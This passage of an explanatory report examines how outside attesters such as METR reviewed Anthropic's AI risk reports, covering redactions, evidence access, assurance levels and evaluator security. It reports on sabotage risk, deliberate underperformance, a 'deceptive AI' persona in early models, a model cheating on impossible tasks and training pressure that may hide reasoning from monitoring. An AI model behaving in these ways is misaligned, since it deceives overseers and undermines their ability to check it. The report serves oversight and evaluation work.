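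METR had passed on the same mistake two months earlier. Anthropic also used the survey in a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, where it said that "0 of 16 participants" thought the model could become a replacement. METR objected in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, that this somewhat overstated the results, because five people had answered differently before the follow-up. But it also wrote that all five later changed their answers to negative ones. METR corrected the count only after Anthropic gave it more details about the follow-up. An attester that works from a developer's summary can easily repeat an error in it, even while criticising the summary for something else.

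### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report when it agreed that the risk was very low. It had run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and by May the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the original report.

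METR gave separate ratings for the reasoning behind a claim, how clearly Anthropic had presented the information, and whether METR agreed. The ratings below are from the updated version of its review.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
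| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |

METR accepted that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but it was uncertain whether the first claim was enough to establish the second. One reason is that AI could speed up research enormously before automating all of it. A model might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the overall direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early proxy for other fields. It thought Anthropic was probably right that dangerous automation would appear in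 AI research first, but said it lacked the expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity to investigate this deeply.

METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. Because METR already believed that conclusion based on outside evidence, even a serious gap in Anthropic's argument did not count as critical. METR said that without that evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if the answers were not good enough. A reader who skims the review for critical issues will find none and might wrongly conclude that the argument was sound.

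The outside evidence also came too late to help with the original decision. Months of uneventful public use are good evidence that Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, but they show little about whether the same survey would have caught a dangerous model. A company has to know that before it deploys the next model. METR limited its agreement to Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, and said it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

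A single overall opinion, like the one an auditor gives on a company's accounts, would have hidden most of this. METR could truthfully have published one sentence agreeing that the risk was very low. Readers would have taken that as an endorsement of Anthropic's evidence, which METR had found inadequate.

An attester must also make clear which version of a document it is judging. METR wrote two reviews of the section. In the original, it assessed Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April 2026 and rated the miscounted answer as a significant issue. In the updated review, it assumed that Anthropic would correct the count and add the word "modest", which was in the survey's question about improvements to scaffolding but missing from the report. The omission made the results look slightly more reassuring than they were. The "sufficient" ratings for information therefore apply partly to text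 that Anthropic had not yet published. METR advised readers to use the original review and promised a further update if the final changes affected its opinions.

### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, covers the period up to 15 July. METR reviewed two sections and had very different access for each.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) covers the danger that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from this danger from very low in February to low in August. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR had agreed to do the review before Anthropic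 announced closer access for evaluators, and expected different terms in future.

The section was better suited to outside review than the one METR had examined in May. In May, METR had to identify the main claims itself because Anthropic had not marked them. In August, Anthropic set out the argument on misalignment as eight numbered claims, some with numbered parts. Claim 3, for example, is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", and four narrower claims support it. This partly addresses Cotra's complaint about the lack of structured claims. An attester can state which claims it endorses and which it rejects.

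A reviewer who has only the report can judge whether the evidence described there supports the conclusion, and can compare the conclusion with what it already knows about the models. But it cannot tell whether the developer has described the evidence correctly. If the internal report contained a miscount like the one in the staff survey, a careful reader could still miss it.

METR had much more information when it reviewed the other section. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, was part of METR's larger investigation of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR read a private version of the risk report and extensive other unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early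 warning threshold.

METR was answering two separate questions here: whether the models were dangerous, and whether Anthropic had applied its own policy correctly. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the two conditions of the AI research threshold in the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than, say, faster growth in computing power.

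A model can cross an early warning threshold while the risk is still low, because the threshold is meant to give advance notice. Anthropic would break its policy only if it failed to do what the policy requires after a model crosses. METR's finding therefore casts doubt on Anthropic's judgement that the threshold had not yet been reached, but it does not show that the company broke its policy.

The evidence may not allow a firmer verdict. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the range around METR's estimate of the speed-up by October at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of two lies well inside that range. Even with an exact measurement of speed, the attester would still have to separate the effect of AI from that of other inputs to settle the second condition. Cotra, who did not work on METR's investigation and read only the published version,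 concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by November. In the same week, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Another question about the August report was whether its public summary matched the evidence. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". News outlets repeated this, including Benzinga in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators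 implied a speed-up of 1.97.

The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, since 1.97 is less than two. But it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold in Anthropic's policy and how unsure the company was about which side it was on. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An attester that checked only whether the words were compatible with the evidence would have approved them. When auditors say that accounts are presented "fairly", their opinion is meant to rule out accounts that are accurate line by line but misleading overall. An AI attester that vouches for a summary should likewise check whether it gives the same impression as the full evidence.

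Outsiders can judge some of this without an attester. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had several times conceded versions of Mowshowitz's objections in the August report without changing its conclusions. Anyone can check for that kind of flaw, because the concessions and the conclusions are both published. But outsiders could not have learned from the published text that the private version stated the factor of two with less certainty.

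Readers should also check which sections an attester reviewed. METR's May review of the February report excluded the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Its two reviews of the August report covered misalignment and automated research, but Anthropic's disclosure about the contractors' 133 million unfiltered exchanges was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. METR could have been right about everything it reviewed without having any view on that disclosure. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the authority to request an external review of the August report and had not done so.

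### Four tests for redactions

An attester with both the full and public versions of a report can also say whether the developer was right to remove the missing material. METR has used four tests to judge this.

1. Scope. What kinds of information did the developer remove, and how much?
2. Justification. Does METR generally agree with the reasons the developer gives publicly?
3. Balance. Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
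4. Materiality. Do any of the redactions matter to METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low.

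METR found that the redactions were relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how the models differed across generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic had marked each one where it removed text. Only someone who has compared the redacted and unredacted versions can confirm this, and METR considered it valuable to do so publicly because readers could then be more confident that the rest of the report was intact.

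METR also accepted Anthropic's reasons for withholding information, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information, and judged the balance reasonable. In each case, it thought disclosure would have done little for transparency or safety, or would have made things worse.

Two of the redactions were material to METR's assessment. One concerned the increase in "effective compute" used to train Opus 4, a measure that combines the amount of computation with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic used this increase to rule out a dramatic jump in ability over an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Such a jump would have made experience with the earlier model a poor guide to Opus 4. The other redaction concerned the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which readers would need to know to judge whether a report mainly about Opus 4 also applied to Opus 4.1.

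METR asked Anthropic to summarise this information for the public. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, along with some details of how the two models differed. The public learned that the estimate existed and who had seen it, but not what it was. METR thought it appropriate to withhold the estimate and the details. A redaction can therefore be justified even when the missing information is important to the conclusion. An attestation is most useful in these cases, because readers cannot complete the argument without one.

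METR said it agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.1 on the basis of redacted information, but that it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute. It was vouching only that the hidden figures, if correct, supported the argument. A reader who knew only that METR had seen the figures might assume it had also confirmed them.

METR's March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 covered five redactions, each of which Anthropic had explained in a footnote. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted the labels overall, but noted that one of these passages contained no intellectual property and was commercially sensitive instead. Anthropic had labelled the fifth as a matter of public safety, and METR thought "public safety and operational security reasons" would be more accurate. The wording matters because the label is often all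 that readers have to go on, and it affects who might reasonably ask to see the text. A legislator, for example, might push harder to see a commercial secret than a passage withheld for public safety.

On balance, METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It made one exception, saying that Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside. It did not identify the passage, so readers could not press Anthropic about it. METR also reported that the redacted information had not greatly influenced its conclusions.

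These tests require different kinds of judgement. METR is well placed to report what Anthropic removed and whether the removals affected its own reasoning, because those are facts about documents it has read and work it has done. Weighing a company's commercial interests against the public's interest in knowing is partly a question of values, on which METR's expertise in AI gives it no special authority. A parliamentary committee could read the same passages and reasonably disagree.

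### Evidence that never reached the report

All four tests start from text that the developer wrote and then redacted, so they can't cover evidence that the developer never put in the report.

METR ran into this in March. Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions in private, and much of that information appeared in neither version of the report. METR said it had not reviewed whether each omission was appropriate. Some of the omitted information bore directly on the evidence. Anthropic told METR that one set of experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated what Opus 4.6 could do. METR found this slightly reassuring about the model but slightly worrying about the report, since other experiments might have undetected problems. Anthropic also told METR that an automated scan of its training environments for tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed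 to run on 4% of the environments. A basic human review suggested that those environments were no more worrying than the rest.

Neither fact would have shown up as a redaction. The public learned of both because METR included them in its review.

The gap was wider in May. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in the section on automated research, but the section relied substantially on unpublished evidence. This included internal tests of AI research ability, internal tracking of whether research was accelerating, and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. METR said it had not reviewed whether excluding this material was appropriate. A reader who asked how many redactions the February section contained, and whether they were justified, would therefore have got a reassuring answer that left out almost everything Anthropic had withheld.

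If attesters judge only redactions, they give developers a reason to put less in their reports. A company that writes a full internal report and marks every cut will look more secretive than one that writes a thin report and keeps the rest in its files. An attester could avoid this by asking the developer for a list of all the evidence behind a conclusion, then saying which items are public, which it has seen in private and which nobody outside the company has seen. METR's October 2026 assessment partly did this with a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, although the table covered METR's own findings rather than the developer's report.

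Even with a list, readers may not be able to tell what the missing information is about, though they know something is missing and roughly how much it matters. In that assessment, METR said some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the sensitive information it had agreed to keep out.

### Reviewing an argument, testing a model and reviewing a method

In its reviews of risk reports, METR started from Anthropic's argument. With enough access, an attester that works this way can comment on each of the five claims, but the developer chooses the question. If the developer asks whether a model can fully automate research, the attester has to notice for itself that a partial speed-up might also be dangerous.

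In independent testing, the outsider chooses the question. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists several outside tests of GPT-5, including METR's measurements of how long a task the model could complete and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Such results can help show whether a developer's conclusion is true, but not whether the developer summarised its own evidence correctly, followed its policy or had good reasons for its omissions. METR's May review shows how useful combining the two approaches can be. Its own tests helped it reach a conclusion that Anthropic's survey could not support, and its reading of the survey uncovered problems that no test of the model would have found.

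METR's October 2026 assessment of research at Anthropic went further than testing a model. According to Mowshowitz, the data included measures of training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. METR used these to build its own estimate instead of grading Anthropic's. This puts a new burden on the attester, because readers have much less to compare METR's case with when Anthropic redacts the evidence than when METR reviews a published argument.

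Sometimes an outsider cannot realistically repeat the developer's work. In 2025 OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone could download and retrain. The main safety question was whether a malicious person could retrain them to reach what OpenAI's safety policy calls "High" capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI tested this by retraining the models for harmful tasks itself and measuring the results. This took infrastructure and technical skill that few organisations outside the largest developers have.

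OpenAI therefore asked outside assessors for a methodology review. Over several weeks it gave the assessors records of the models' test runs and details of the retraining, and collected their recommendations. It changed the final retraining process as a result. In its paper and the system card for gpt-oss, OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. METR, one of the reviewers, published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's response in October 2025.

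A methodology review mainly addresses whether the evidence would support the conclusion once collected. The assessors could say whether the retraining was aggressive enough to stand in for a determined attacker and whether the tests measured the right skills. Because they also saw results from gpt-oss, they could judge some of the evidence. But they did not run the experiments, so they had to trust that OpenAI had carried out the final version as described.

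The main advantage of a methodology review is that it can happen early enough to change the work. The gpt-oss reviewers gave their advice while OpenAI could still change the experiment. By contrast, METR recommended a lower answer option for Anthropic's staff survey after Anthropic had already relied on the results. Anyone who had read the questionnaire beforehand could have suggested the same change, and making it then would have taken almost no effort.

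The timing can also weaken a reviewer's independence. A reviewer who has helped to improve a method has a stake in it, and may be less willing to say later that it failed. Auditors have rules against checking their own work for this reason. METR's reviews of written reports raise a milder version of this concern, because Anthropic revises its drafts in response. Between an earlier version of the October 2025 review and the published one, significant issues fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine. The public got a better report, and OpenAI's experiment was probably better too. But when a developer has adopted an outsider's advice on how to run a test, it would be safer for someone else to vouch for the result.

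## Getting access to the confidential evidence and testing it

An attester that reads only a developer's report has to trust the facts in it, unless it has deeper access and can check some of them itself. Its ability to rule out error or deceit depends on where it got its information, and most attestations mix sources of very different strength.

### Five kinds of evidence

The hypothetical developer from the previous section reported that outside testers attacked its filter 200 times and got past it twice. An attester could check that claim in five ways, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

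The attester could ask the developer whether there were really 200 attacks. The developer may discover a mistake while preparing its answer, and if it lies, it has at least made a specific statement that someone can later prove false. But the attester will learn nothing if the developer lies, or if it is wrong and sees no reason to check again.

The developer could supply a summary, such as a table of attacks by type of tester. The attester can then check whether the numbers add up and agree with other documents. For example, 120 attacks by professionals and 90 by amateurs don't match a reported total of 200. But a careful liar would make the table consistent, and a consistent table can still contain an honest miscount, as happened in Anthropic's staff survey.

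With the raw logs, the attester can recount the attacks and find the 30 that the developer dropped. To deceive the attester, the developer would then have to forge or withhold records, which takes more work and probably more accomplices. The attester's chance of finding damaging records also depends on who picks the sample. If 20 out of 1,000 records are damaging and the attester draws 50 at random, it has nearly a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one of them, but that chance may be zero if the developer picks the 50.

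Interviews with employees can reveal problems that the records don't show, such as a batch of attacks missing from the logs or a written policy that everybody ignores. But staff forget things, know only their own part of the company and may fear for their jobs, so logs are better evidence for a number.

Finally, the attester can run its own attacks on the filter, which can expose a flaw in the developer's method that everyone inside the company overlooked. The developer could still cheat by supplying a different version of the filter from the one its customers use. An attester can also learn little from tests about the past, such as how the company trained a model, so it needs to examine records and interview people as well.

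The volume of evidence in an assessment can make it look stronger than it is. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests of ability), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic also gave METR ten business days of access to the model, which it used to run a few tests of its own. These covered far less ground than the benchmarks, but METR did not have to take their results on trust, as it did with the benchmark scores, which Anthropic had summarized.

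### The assurance checklist

METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report drew on all five kinds of evidence, though very unevenly. METR began on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small team the draft report and its planned redactions. Anthropic also shared a critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below its ASL-4 threshold for autonomy. METR did not say who had picked the samples. Anthropic let METR ask Apollo Research what it had seen while testing an early version of Opus 4, which gave METR a source outside the company.

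METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. METR had used a similar list with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5. The assumptions included these:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in its training.
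- METR's access was good enough to draw out performance comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen internally.
- Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem.
- Anthropic had no other information that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities could be.

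Most of these assumptions are that something did not happen, which an outsider can hardly establish by testing a model. The checklist therefore requires the company to confirm them. If the company confirms a false assumption, it has made a misstatement, whereas leaving a fact out of a report could be an oversight. The last assumption is useful because METR can't ask about something it has never heard of.

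METR could not publish the answers. The public can read the questions and knows that Anthropic completed the list, but not which assumptions it confirmed.

After reading the answers and the unredacted report, METR asked for more detail in five areas. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring, and what it had done about a "deceptive AI" persona seen in early versions of the model. Anthropic supplied evidence on both. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risk. The other two questions, about training pressure and computing power, were harder to answer.

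### A correction and a single interview

In its checklist answers, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later published information on how it had dealt with such pressure in Opus 4 and two newer models.

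The mistake mattered because Anthropic used the model's reasoning as evidence about its intentions. If training discourages a model from writing down certain thoughts, their absence from its reasoning is less reassuring. METR drew on the finding for one of the significant issues remaining in its published review, but still agreed that the risk of sabotage was low.

Anthropic's staff, not METR, found the evidence behind this correction, because METR had asked them to explain an answer instead of accepting it. METR attributed the original answer to miscommunication inside the company. The checklist therefore worked well against an honest error, but a company that meant to deceive METR could have repeated its first answer and invented details.

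METR had planned a check that would be harder to defeat. It asked to hold structured interviews with Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers. If they independently gave the same account, METR would have some reason to believe it. Anthropic used its workplace chat system to ask for knowledgeable volunteers, and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it finished the review, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

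One interview is weak evidence. If a fifth of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong, METR would have had an 80% chance of missing them by interviewing one employee chosen at random. It would have needed 11 such interviews to bring that chance below 10%. Volunteers are not a random sample, because an employee who disagreed with the company might be unusually keen or unusually reluctant to come forward.

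Two of METR's checks also conflicted. METR had asked Anthropic to let employees read the checklist answers so that anyone who spotted a false one could object. But an employee who has read those answers can no longer give an independent account in an interview. An attester could avoid this by interviewing employees before the developer circulates its answers.

### Figures that METR could not verify

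METR asked about the growth in effective compute between models, which Anthropic used to argue that Opus 4 was not a dramatic jump over its predecessor. Anthropic at first told METR only a little about its method. It later explained how it estimated the gains from better algorithms, and told METR whether the model's final score on SWE-Bench, a software engineering test, was consistent with a forecast from early in one stage of training. METR still could not directly verify the estimates.

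Growth in effective compute is hard to verify because it combines growth in the amount of computation with gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much computation and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown six times. An attester with the right records could check the amount of computation. The gain in efficiency is an estimate, usually from experiments that compare old methods with new ones, so an attester would have to examine or repeat those experiments. If the algorithms were actually four times as efficient, effective compute would have grown 12 times instead of six.

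METR had already measured how long a task Opus 4 could complete, and a dramatic jump in ability should have shown up in those measurements. They could therefore support the conclusion Anthropic drew from the figures, but they could not confirm the figures themselves.

### Doubts resolved in private

In its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR introduced the label "Issue resolved by private correspondence" for objections it had dropped after Anthropic privately gave it information or reasoning that was not in the report.

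One of these objections concerned Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.6 was much less prone than earlier models to refuse tasks related to AI safety research. METR had thought the statement meant little unless Anthropic analysed the cause. Anthropic then told METR something about the cause, and METR withdrew the objection. Readers never learn what Anthropic said, so they can't tell whether it would have satisfied them.

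METR revealed more in another case. It had suggested that Anthropic read the records of a test with impossible tasks to see whether the model wrote down its reasoning when it decided to cheat. METR published Anthropic's reply, which was that the model generally did. Readers know the answer but still have only Anthropic's word for it.

A third objection was that Anthropic had reported that one test failed to bring out the model's full ability, but had not given the result. Anthropic told METR privately that the model had performed poorly, then added information to the next version of its report, so readers of the final report no longer had to rely on a private message. METR dropped the objection from its updated review.

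METR had rated all three of these issues as minor, so the secrecy did not hide how a major objection was resolved. Private information could also count against Anthropic. After Anthropic explained how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in scale and training, METR doubted that the older model's behaviour was strong evidence about the newer one.

Private answers get less scrutiny than published ones because only a handful of people read a message to METR, while any current or former employee might notice a false sentence in a public report. A developer could reduce this problem by showing its private answers to its own staff, as METR requested for the checklist.

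### AI Assurance Levels

Readers need to be able to tell a review based on the developer's answers from one based on direct evidence, and Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. Each level is a combination of access, time and methods, and higher levels rule out more ways that a review could be wrong.

| Level | Access | Duration | What it can exclude | What it cannot exclude |
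|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of a model, used through an ordinary software connection; a little unpublished information about that system | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take special skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Some of the model's internals; unredacted safety cases; samples of training logs; computing records; interviews across the company | At least several months | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; failure to follow policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
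| 3, high | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Several years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

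The biggest change comes between levels 2 and 3. At levels 1 and 2, auditors look mainly for mistakes and carelessness and assume the company is not actively deceiving them. At level 3 they also try to detect deceit, but Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical reader would still not rely on the result when the stakes were very high. They modelled level 4 partly on arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can, and suggest it might one day be needed to check an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

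They estimated that a level 1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, while levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. They called these estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 possibly during 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

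### METR's reviews on the scale

The October 2025 review fits near the top of level 1. METR worked on it for about ten weeks and saw the unredacted report, which is more than level 1 requires. But the review falls short of level 2, where an auditor should base its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathered directly, because METR relied heavily on Anthropic's answers.

The March 2026 review also belongs at level 1. METR took about a month, asked more than two dozen questions and had its own measurements of the model's abilities, but it again had only Anthropic's word for many of the answers. The May review of the section on automated research is similar, although METR had seen some of the unpublished evidence through other work with Anthropic.

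The October 2026 review of the misalignment section falls below level 1 because Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Even a level 1 auditor would also test the system and interview key staff.

METR had by far the best access for its two publications of November 2026, on the pace of research at Anthropic and on the matching section of the August risk report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The depth of this work was close to level 2, but METR examined a single question, and a level 2 audit should also cover the company's broader practices.

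Even with this access, METR was unsure of the answer. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's main index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny adds that other reasonable choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. More access to Anthropic might help to test the first possibility, but the second also depends on how other companies train their models.

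A single level for a whole review can also mislead. In October 2025, METR compared the redacted and unredacted reports itself, so it had direct evidence for its statement that Anthropic had marked every redaction. In the same review, it accepted the effective-compute estimates without verifying them. Attesters would help readers more by saying how they know each important claim.

### Every outsider is another possible leak

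Developers have good reason to hesitate before granting the access that higher levels require. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list seven risks of giving outsiders access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. An intruder might steal the model, reconstruct its abilities from its outputs, tamper with it or get around its safeguards. The evaluator might accidentally expose secrets, have its login details stolen, or keep access after the evaluation ends. The paper, written for the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and concludes that each step towards deeper access allows a more rigorous evaluation but increases the security risk.

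An attester that mostly reads documents and talks to staff is unlikely to lose a model's weights. But it does learn secrets, such as how a model was trained, and its evaluators will still know them after the developer revokes their access. METR (2026) describes its precautions in *How We Protect Confidential Information*. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR itself. Staff refer to an unreleased model only by a codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs.

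Many of the rules guard against carelessness. A meeting title can reveal a secret if it appears on the display outside a conference room. An employee who truthfully denies having access to one model may reveal, by elimination, which one METR does have. METR also warns staff against betting on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

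Strict secrecy can make an attestation less reliable because fewer colleagues can check the work. At the start of the October 2025 review, only a small group inside METR could see Anthropic's material. METR was later able to share information about the report and its review with the rest of its core staff, who could then look for mistakes the small group had missed.

An independent auditor has also examined the security of the platform that METR uses for its evaluations, and the auditor's report appears in METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). A type 1 report, unlike a type 2 report, covers only the design of the security controls at one date.

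*Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents in 2026 that METR called near-misses. In one, in March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to publicly available models. The key was on a server that a researcher had set up personally, outside METR's main systems. Over three weeks the attackers used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the models' developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations routinely use enormous amounts of computing. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, so the attackers could not get any from the server.

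The second incident came closer to exposing developers' secrets. In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to advanced models systematically probed METR's public systems. During the same period, METR had accidentally left a way into a database of unpublished evaluation results. The database should have held only material from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive data had been added by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid them a reward. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or seen anything unpublished.

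METR responded by separating its public services from its internal systems, hiring a head of security and paying consultants to attack its defences. Its consultants also confirmed its findings about the first incident. Developers deciding whether to trust METR with their secrets have to rely on METR's own account for much of the rest, just as the public has to rely on developers' accounts.

### Safer ways to give access

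The simplest way to keep documents from leaking is to have evaluators work on the developer's premises. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred on-site work but considered it unfeasible at the time. By October 2026 Anthropic was doing it on a small scale, giving six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

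Having evaluators use the developer's equipment keeps secrets within the company, but it may also let the developer watch what they do. Brundage and colleagues recommend monitored company devices for reading sensitive material, and separate test environments that the developer can't observe or influence. Otherwise the developer could learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them. They also suggest borrowing the "clean teams" used in company mergers, whose members can see both sides' secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would create a conflict of interest. An attester that works for several competing developers could use separate teams in the same way.

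For remote work, both papers propose secure enclaves. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read the data inside. A developer could load its model weights and an attester could load its test questions without either getting access to what the other loaded, and only the agreed results would come out. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

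An enclave works better for running a test than for conducting an investigation. The attester still needs proof that the developer loaded the model its customers use. It also needs to know what to ask. The error about training pressure, for example, came to light through a conversation about how Anthropic had trained its models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse records too sensitive to share. The attester would then rely on summaries again and would have to check the system that wrote them.

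Developers and auditors will still disagree about some requests for access. A developer can easily cite security as a reason to refuse, because an outsider can't fully judge the danger without seeing the material. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle such disputes quickly. They think an auditor should count it against a company if it refuses access without an adequate reason.

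## Wording the statement and securing the right to publish it

After examining the evidence, an attester writes a statement of its conclusion, which the developer may have a contractual right to change or block. Company auditors take most of their wording from a standard, but AI attesters mostly write their own, so readers can learn much more from one statement than from another based on the same work.

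### Two versions of one attestation

Take the developer whose filter faced 200 attacks, call it Larkfield, and suppose that an outside group called Tern has checked its claim. Tern could publish this invented statement:

> We independently reviewed Larkfield's safeguards against biological misuse. Larkfield gave us extensive access and answered our questions. We found the safeguards robust and broadly agree with Larkfield's assessment of the risk.

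Or it could publish this one:

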